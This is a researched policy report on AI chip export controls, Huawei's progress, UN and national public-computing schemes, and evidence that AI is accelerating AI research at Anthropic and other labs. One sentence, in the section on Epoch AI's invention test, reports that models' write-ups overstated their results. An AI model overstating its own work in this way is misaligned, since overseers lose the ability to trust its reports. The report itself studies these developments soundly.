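Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has overtaken Nvidia as the country's main source of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. Its output is still small by world standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are also slower, they add up to less than 4 percent of the computing power.

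Epoch AI reached this figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get for each type of chip. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips to feed data to the processor quickly, is the scarcest part. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

The United States weakened its policy of early denial by restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than two years after it first restricted AI chips. By then, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei then has only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

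Epoch AI expects China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to ease by 2028, but its chips to fall further behind Nvidia's. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, and this should fall to 11 times by 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. Much of Nvidia's per-gigabyte advantage comes from manufacturing. Export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so its leading chipmaker can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

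CANN is Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train a model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented.

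Chinese chips show signs of improvement. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and have begun to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. A training run of that size would be stronger evidence of progress than running finished models, because it requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks.

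### Do the controls protect Huawei's home market?

The main objection to the controls is that they start a second reinforcing loop. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to use Huawei's. Their work exposes faults in Huawei's CANN software, Huawei fixes them, and the next developer has less reason to want Nvidia's chips. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, warns that if Washington later relaxed the controls, Chinese customers could already be settled with local suppliers and developers locked into domestic software.

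Arthur's model of adoption helps show when this would happen. In the earlier example, a buyer who prefers product A by 3.5 points still chooses B once B leads by four users. If a ban forces the first four buyers to take B, the fifth would therefore choose B even without the ban. Export controls would have this effect if Chinese developers benefit mainly from other users in China, who share their engineers and suppliers. If they also benefit from the work of Nvidia's users abroad, Nvidia keeps its lead. For now the second case fits better, since Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

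IFP, a think tank in Washington, gives two replies to the argument that chip export controls help Huawei by removing a competitor. The first is that controls on manufacturing equipment prevent Huawei from making enough chips even for its home market. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, removing a competitor does not increase its sales. The second is that the Chinese government would create demand for domestic chips anyway.

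The second reply has good support. Huawei first released CANN in 2018, before the United States placed the company on its trade blacklist in 2019. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip, so it was evidently willing to protect Huawei's market even without American restrictions on those sales.

The first reply is convincing about the number of chips but less so about software. Even if a ban doesn't change Huawei's sales, it may lead China's best programmers to spend their time on CANN. The reply also depends on the equipment controls working. If they failed while the chip ban remained, Huawei would have a protected market and the means to supply it.

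Selling chips to China also has risks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The January rule makes that scenario unlikely, because its cap would require American customers to receive six million H200s first, slightly more than the total number of chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. But even a few hundred thousand H200s would be a large addition to China's supply.

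A better test would compare how Huawei behaves when Nvidia's chips are available and when they are not. If manufacturing is the main limit, Huawei's output should follow the supply of memory and hardly react to American licences. If protection from Nvidia matters more, Huawei should have unsold chips or cut its prices when Nvidia returns, and developers with access to both should start fewer projects on CANN. The return of the H20 could have provided this test, but China's import restrictions prevented it. Licences for the H200 offer another chance if both governments let enough chips through.

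For this decade, the evidence favours the reply about manufacturing. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That would be at most about 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The objection is stronger for the 2030s. Since Huawei cannot print smaller transistors, it plans to stack layers of processing circuits, and the United States does not restrict most of the machines that bond the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the last quarter. Huawei doesn't plan to use stacking in its AI chips until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits in 2028. But the controls have given Huawei a strong reason to develop the technique,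 and what it learns will remain useful whatever happens to the controls.

### Does a bigger lead speed up a race?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worry that a state may accept risks it would rather avoid because it fears falling behind. This structural risk applies to both countries. A chip ban gives the Chinese government a reason to spend more on AI and to distrust American proposals to slow down. The American government adds to the pressure by seeking the largest possible lead, because it then has to treat every Chinese advance as a loss, however far ahead it already is.

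Supporters of the controls can answer that a lead makes it easier to be cautious. Suppose the United States wanted six extra months to test a dangerous capability before anyone developed it further. It could run the tests and stay ahead if its lead were 14 months, but it would fall behind if its lead were only four. A rival with few chips is also less able to pressure the United States into moving faster. And China might have raced even without the controls, since in 2022 Sullivan already described a competitor "determined to overtake" the United States. If so, the controls may have slowed China without causing the race.

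Sullivan later defended this approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. His advice was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition intensively so that it does not turn into conflict. He thinks deep diplomatic engagement can prevent that even if AI becomes very powerful. He helped design the policy, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

Diplomacy and export controls can also interfere with each other. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation that the United States had to let Nvidia sell to China again to restart Chinese shipments of important supply-chain materials. Trading chips for materials may ease tension, but China's chip shortage can compound only if it lasts. A policy that changes every few months gives Chinese companies reason to stockpile chips while sales are open and to keep developing alternatives in case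 sales close again.

Competition between American companies also weakens the argument that a lead over China gives developers time for caution. If OpenAI spent six months on extra tests, Anthropic or Google could overtake it long before a Chinese company did. Export controls lengthen the lead over China but do not change that competition. To turn the lead into time for testing, the American government would need rules that made all of its leading developers wait.

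## The United Nations, public computing and countries that start behind

Most countries have very little AI computing power of their own. They can buy access to a foreign chatbot within minutes, but they may have few engineers who can adapt it, little written material in their own languages and no way to check whether it is safe. Each of these shortages can make the others worse.

In 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI. Its Secretary-General, António Guterres, has proposed a $3 billion fund for countries that lack AI capacity. India and the EU already pay for public computing of their own. These sums are tiny beside private spending, so they could pay for a lot of work adapting existing models, but not for competing with the companies that build the strongest ones.

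### How one shortage leads to the next

Ethiopia has about 130 million people and an income per head of roughly $1,000 a year. In early 2025, about one person in five was online. A top Nvidia GPU costs around $30,000, or about thirty times the annual income per head. Universities without such chips struggle to train AI researchers, and graduates who want to do this work have a reason to emigrate. That leaves fewer specialists to collect and check text in the country's languages. The Wikipedia in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in northern Ethiopia and Eritrea, has only a few hundred articles, compared with about seven million in English.

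AI systems make dangerous mistakes in languages with little text for them to learn from. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that machine translation has confused smallpox with syphilis in Tigrinya, and turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. People avoid such a system, so it earns little and its owner has no commercial reason to improve it.

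A hypothetical example shows when this becomes a trap. Suppose maintaining a good model for a language costs $2 million a year and each user brings in $5 a year. The model needs 400,000 users to break even. That is 0.4 percent of speakers for a language with 100 million, but 5 percent for Tigrinya, which has 8 million. If only one in five Tigrinya speakers is online, the model needs a quarter of those online to use it.

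If 4 percent of Tigrinya speakers use the model, the company loses money and lets it deteriorate, which drives more users away. If 6 percent use it, the profit pays for improvements that attract others. So, as in the three-ball urn, a subsidy that ends when 4 percent use the model achieves little, while one that ends at 8 percent may never have to resume. Lowering the cost also works. If using an existing model cuts the yearly bill to $200,000, half a percent of speakers is enough to cover it.

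There is fair evidence for the separate links in this loop, but nobody has measured how strongly the links reinforce one another in any particular country. The panel writes only that unequal access "may even reinforce" existing inequalities.

### Measuring the gap

The panel's main figure for computing power comes from a list of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of their combined power, China 15 percent and all other countries 10 percent. The list is incomplete because companies keep many clusters secret, and it leaves out small university machines. Epoch AI's wider estimate, which covers chips added since 2022, puts the share outside the United States and China at about 18 percent, still very little for some 190 countries.

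Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu at Oxford University instead asked where customers can rent AI chips. They recorded which chips the big cloud companies offered in each of their data-centre regions. Only 30-odd countries had any to rent. This method misses private and government machines, and an Ethiopian company can still rent chips in another country. But the company would then depend on foreign law as well as a foreign supplier, and it would need foreign currency to pay.

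UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, scored 170 countries on internet access, skills, research, industry and finance for its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. Rich countries lead the ranking, but India came 36th, far higher than expected for its income. Starting poor therefore does not determine where a country ends up, at least if it has a huge number of engineers.

*The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), puts the number of AI users at 1.2 billion after three years, with nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. But roughly five in six people live in those countries, so the figures imply that about 12 percent of their people use AI, compared with 26 percent elsewhere. The gap between individual countries is much wider. Two in three people use AI tools in some high-income economies, compared with close to 5 percent in many low-income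 ones.

UNDP warns in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that these gaps could grow, mainly because countries start from such uneven positions. Microsoft's estimates, which adjust usage data from its own products for differences in devices and internet access, allow a test over a short period. Between the first and second halves of 2025, the share of working-age people using AI rose from 22.9 to 24.7 percent in the global North and from 13.1 to 14.1 percent in the global South. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points, which Microsoft called a widening divide. Yet the North's rate was 1.75 times the South's in both periods, so its lead stayed proportional, as in Pólya's original urn.

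Two half-years are too few to establish a trend. Use also cannot rise above 100 percent, so poorer countries will probably catch up on this measure eventually, as they did with mobile phones. Model production has no such limit. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to Stanford University figures that the panel cites.

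### Cheaper ways to catch up

A country does not need to build a frontier model to benefit from AI. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises a brief the panel published in November. Developers can download a model's weights for free, rent computing power for a short time and train the model further on carefully chosen local text. The panel considers data the most reusable part of this work and the part that attracts the least investment. For example, a checked collection of Tigrinya medical phrases would still be useful after the model trained on it had become obsolete.

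Buyers everywhere also gain from the steep fall in the price of using AI models. Speakers of small languages gain less than the headline price suggests, because providers charge by the token and the providers' software often splits text in these languages into many more tokens. A sentence that takes four times as many tokens as its English translation costs four times as much to process.

Some of the best results come from systems with a single task. The UN panel describes software that helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and saved thousands from preventable blindness. It worked because a network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. In a test of first-line medical triage, an assistant built into one country's national health app was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for a similar foreign system. These are selected successes,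 and they depended on institutions that many poor countries lack.

The record on language is worse. The panel cites recent studies in which the performance gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. Of the more than 7,000 languages in use, over 1,000 already have the speakers, digital material and institutions needed for useful AI, and the obstacle for them is apparently investment. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training text. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* recommends developing test questions with native speakers, a modest step that a country can take without owning any GPUs.

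### The UN's panel and conference

The General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance with one resolution in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess the science but may not prescribe policy, and their mandate excludes military AI. In 2026 they published a preliminary report in July, a brief on AI agents in September and the brief on national capacity in November. Their first full report is due in 2027.

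The Dialogue met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. The main product was a non-binding summary by the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia.

Even so, the meeting filled a gap. An earlier UN advisory group had found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Attending doesn't give a country influence over a company in California, but governments that share information can at least ask suppliers for the same things.

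Neither body can inspect a model, demand a company's test results, set a binding standard or order anyone to share computing power. The panel acknowledges that government experts mainly see the tests developers choose to show them. The United States, where most of the important companies are based, was one of two countries that voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. In September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

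Because the panel's narrow mandate gives it no power over policy, it is less worth capturing, and governments that would never accept UN inspectors can accept its scientific reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, points to climate change and biodiversity as fields where scientific assessments helped bring about collective action. However, those assessments took years to influence treaties, and AI changes between one panel report and the next.

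At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants it within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor.

### A fund that is still a proposal

In 2024 governments asked UN Secretary-General Guterres for ways to finance AI capacity through voluntary contributions. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes his report, which sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" (tier 0) to "AI developers" (tier 4). A fund of $1 billion to $3 billion would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years and help some others reach tier 2. The fund would pay for skills, computing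 power, data and models, and each country would write a national strategy.

By February 2026 the fund's target was $3 billion, which Guterres called less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue (UN News, 2026). In July, Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported from Kenya that he was still promising recommendations, and in late November allAfrica still described the fund as a proposal. It is unclear how much money, if any, governments have pledged.

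Dividing $3 billion equally among 100 countries would give each one $30 million, enough to buy about 1,000 top GPUs at $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Participants at the Barbados summit suggested shared regional pools of GPUs, which would get more use out of each chip. If ten universities each use their own chips a fifth of the time, a shared pool with a third as many chips in total could do the same work and still have spare capacity, though the universities would have to agree on whose jobs run first.

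How long support lasts may matter as much as how large it is. In the language example, support has to last until enough people use the model to sustain it, and two to four years may be too short for a country that must first train the people who will build it. Donors give voluntarily and can also stop at any time. Spending first on data and on training people would limit the loss if they did, because both would remain useful, whereas GPUs age and need electricity every day.

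### Slow risks in the International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is another international assessment of AI. It drew on more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. Like the UN panel, it makes no specific policy recommendations. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also co-chairs the panel, so any agreement between the two is not fully independent.

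Bengio and colleagues treat labour market change and the loss of human autonomy as risks from the wide use of AI rather than from a single fault or attack. They find no clear effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers. The UN panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 percent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions.

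The slower danger is that firms that hire fewer beginners today will have fewer experienced staff in ten years and then need AI more. Nobody can test this yet, because companies have only used generative AI widely since the end of 2022.

People who rely on AI may lose the skill to work or judge without it, and so lose some autonomy. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a growth in about 28 percent before the introduction and 22 percent after it. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so differences between patients may explain part of the drop.

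The UN panel describes a randomised experiment in Türkiye in which nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without AI. An ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, but its users did worse on a later test without AI than students who had practised without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent and reduced the later harm. Dependence therefore seems to result partly from a chatbot's design, and schools can choose a better design before the habit forms.

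Both effects appeared within months. The panel admits that existing evidence consists of snapshots and does not follow people over the years it would take for such changes to add up. Most of it also comes from rich, English-speaking countries. The International Monetary Fund finds that fewer jobs in emerging and developing economies are exposed to AI, which may delay both the harm and the gains there. A delay would also give those countries time to record skills and employment before AI becomes common, providing a baseline that richer countries mostly failed to collect.

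### Public computing in India and Europe

The Indian government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, a little under half of it for computing. Private data-centre companies bid to supply the machines, which the government does not own, and the state pays up to 40 percent of the cost for approved start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies. By early 2026 the scheme offered about 38,000 GPUs and similar chips at an average of 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour, well below the usual commercial price for a top chip.

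The best-known user is Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru that the government chose to build a model for Indian languages. It received 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, about 18 million GPU-hours. In February 2026 it presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters.

The EU puts public money into the machines themselves. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer with technical help for its users. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on these centres and on supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. Start-ups and small companies can use the centres free for research and innovation. A middle-sized grant allows up to 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 100 GPUs for about three weeks. Sarvam's allocation was about 360 times as large. India's approach reaches fewer companies, but it gives them a chance to train a large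 model from scratch.

Private spending far exceeds the budgets of both programmes. The UN panel projects that five American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle, will invest $770 billion in 2026, or about $2.1 billion a day. At that rate, they match India's five-year budget in 14 hours and Europe's seven-year budget in less than a week. India's 38,000 chips equal about 0.6 percent of the number Nvidia is expected to ship this year.

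However, much of the private computing power serves paying customers, and none of it is available to a doctoral student in Chennai at 75 cents an hour. A fairer test is whether the schemes enable work that would not otherwise have happened. Sarvam had already raised money from investors and might have rented chips without help. Free hours may also go mostly to organisations that are good at writing applications. Where qualified applicants outnumber the places, a government could test the loop directly, at almost no extra cost, by holding a lottery and checking three years later whether the winners had built more and kept more of their staff in the country than the other applicants.

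### Do these schemes deepen dependence?

Critics object that public computing sends taxpayers' money to the suppliers that countries already depend on. JUPITER, the German supercomputer at the centre of one AI factory, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips, and students who learn on it get used to Nvidia's CUDA software. The panel partly accepts this point, noting that wider access to computing would open new markets for suppliers.

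But without the schemes, most of these users would probably rent the same chips from an American cloud company. They would depend on Nvidia about as much, and on the cloud company too. A cloud provider can cut off a customer overnight, whereas a chip maker that stops selling cannot switch off chips already in a public data centre. The owner then has several years to find a replacement, although software updates and spare parts may run out sooner. Nobody can withdraw a model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines.

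Public computing schemes can also support Nvidia's rivals. India's pool includes chips from AMD, Intel, Google and Amazon, though most are Nvidia's, and the Finnish supercomputer LUMI uses AMD's. Governments could go further by reserving a share of free computing hours for other makers' chips and asking large grant holders to publish code that runs on at least two kinds of chip. This would slow some projects, but it would give rival suppliers the users and bug reports they lack.

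The objection is much stronger when a country only hosts foreign-owned machines. Ethiopia sells cheap hydroelectric power to foreign companies that mine bitcoin there, which brings in foreign currency but gives its universities no computing time. An AI data centre on the same terms would raise the country's share in the statistics without helping anyone there build a model. A government selling cheap power could ask for part of the payment in GPU-hours.

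## AI that speeds up AI research, and the rules that try to track it

AI companies use their own models to write code, plan experiments and analyse results, and much of this work goes into the next generation of models. This practice, called AI R&D automation, creates a feedback loop, because better models speed up the research that produces better models. Progress won't necessarily keep accelerating, because research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and some of it has to wait for people or chips.

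In November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Five days later Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up a month earlier. European and Californian rules make developers examine some risks of models they use internally, but do not limit the speed of research or require anyone to measure it.

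### When the loop speeds up

Let *A* be software efficiency, which doubles when a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. A common model of research gives its growth rate as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=k\,E^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where *E* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures returns to effort. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the rate of progress by only 52 percent, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures rising difficulty. If *β* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency reduces the progress that the same effort brings by 29 percent.

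As long as people supply the effort, a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. If AI supplies the effort instead, and *E* grows in proportion to *A*, the growth rate is proportional to *A* to the power *λ* − *β*. Progress then speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
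| Time for ten doublings if the first takes six months | 45 months | 84 months |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 12 months |

With *λ* at 0.6, the doublings shorten fast enough that, in theory, infinitely many of them fit into seven and a half years. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this hyperbolic growth. They note that frictions usually slow such growth into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

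Estimates of *λ* and *β* are too uncertain to show which column is closer to reality. A year of data would hardly help, because the first two doublings take 11.6 months in one column and 12.4 in the other.

### Waiting for people and chips

If AI does four fifths of the work *s* times as fast and the last fifth stays at human speed, the whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/s}.$$

A tenfold speed-up of the automated part makes the whole 3.6 times as fast, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 4.8 times as fast, but the whole can never become more than five times as fast. A commenter discussing an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa applied the same reasoning to programming. If researchers spent half their time on work other than coding, and code could not replace any of that work, faster coding could at most double their output.

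The maximum speedup rises as AI takes over more of the work. If the human share falls from a fifth to a tenth, the maximum rises from five times to ten times, so several years of modest gains would not prove that large ones are impossible.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If *E* combines labour and compute in this way and *λ* is 0.6, the exponent on AI labour alone is 0.33. That is below a *β* of 0.5, so each doubling would take longer than the last unless the company kept adding chips.

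Revenue from better models can help pay for those chips. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

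METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

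Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If the pace of overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability grows with both software and training compute. If each normally contributes half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If software contributes two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Software progress needs both labour and experiments, and if it grows with the square root of labour, tripling it takes nine times the labour.

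Because problems also get harder along the way, Cotra suggests that the present speed-up of labour may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelvefold. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's earlier research found that people judge their own speed-up poorly.

Cotra also warns that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, leads to superintelligence within a year. That would require *λ* to be well above *β*, and a single doubling of the pace cannot show whether it is.

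### Was AI the cause?

METR had to leave out its main reasons for crediting AI, because Anthropic redacted them. This has left room for other explanations.

LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models show no such speedup until late 2025, so its doubling may come from the same advance, a year later. Progress at both companies seems to have moved to a new steady rate, whereas a strongly compounding feedback loop would make it keep accelerating.

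Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform*. The data also fit quite well with a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate.

Tadepalli accepts the acceleration but attributes less than half of it to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, and those chips would account for part of the acceleration. In Tadepalli's formula, tripling software progress takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays constant, but only three times if research compute also triples. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not rule out a contribution from research compute, because a company can also move chips into experiments.

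The dispute is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added the chips because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, the extra experiments are part of the feedback loop. For a regulator, it matters more that the company could not have gone as fast without the chips.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, measurements of pretraining loss for 13 models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training, and OpenAI measured it on internal code that it had kept out of the models' training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Loss is normally an average of negative logarithms, so the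 typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and 17 percent a year later.

AI-assisted research could explain the break where the curve became steep, but so could a backlog of ordinary human work that arrived late and all at once. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

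Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises problems with the measurement too. OpenAI admits it tested on little text. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for the change.

Loss also fails to capture much of the progress in AI. On this measure, GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

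In 2026 the mismatch is reversed: OpenAI's loss has broken its trend, but two indices of capability have not. METR tentatively explains this by differences in how much models gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Steady progress at Google and a failed invention

Google DeepMind's report of October 2026 found no significant speed-up. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, by the news site Decrypt, reports that the lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more compute and investment. Yet in an interview that The News International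 covered on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Kavukcuoglu's remark may reflect a real change since October or a looser use of the term. AI can contribute a lot to research even when progress is only steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed. In the growth equation, a company that needs ever more effort to keep up its pace could get that effort from AI instead of new employees, and its capability index would look the same.

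Tests of single research skills also disagree. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result carried over to a company's own research, chips would limit that research less. In Tadepalli's formula, making research compute 2.3 times as productive raises software progress by about 45 percent. But a leading lab's researchers may well choose experiments better than the recruited experts did.

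In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Their write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and they already knew of the human method.

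These findings can be reconciled because the tests measure different abilities. TasteVal gives the model a defined task and tests how well it picks the next experiment, while Epoch AI asked for a new idea. Genewein and colleagues note that most gains in software efficiency come from many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs, so research can speed up a good deal without such ideas. An AI that finds small improvements quickly could therefore double a company's progress and still fail Epoch AI's test. It is less certain that progress can stay that fast without new ideas, since the small improvements to any one method may run out.

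The companies also differ in their starting points. Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make its acceleration look larger than Google's. METR reports that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already get most questions right. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

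### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Several developers have written triggers for AI R&D automation into their safety policies. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one for AI that speeds up progress substantially beyond the historical rate, but gives no number. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its highest level at either fully automated AI research or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has since been rewriting its safety rules.

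According to Cotra, the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy applies when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Because expected progress counts, the threshold can apply before a year of data has accumulated, but it then depends on a forecast by the same company that has to act when the threshold is met.

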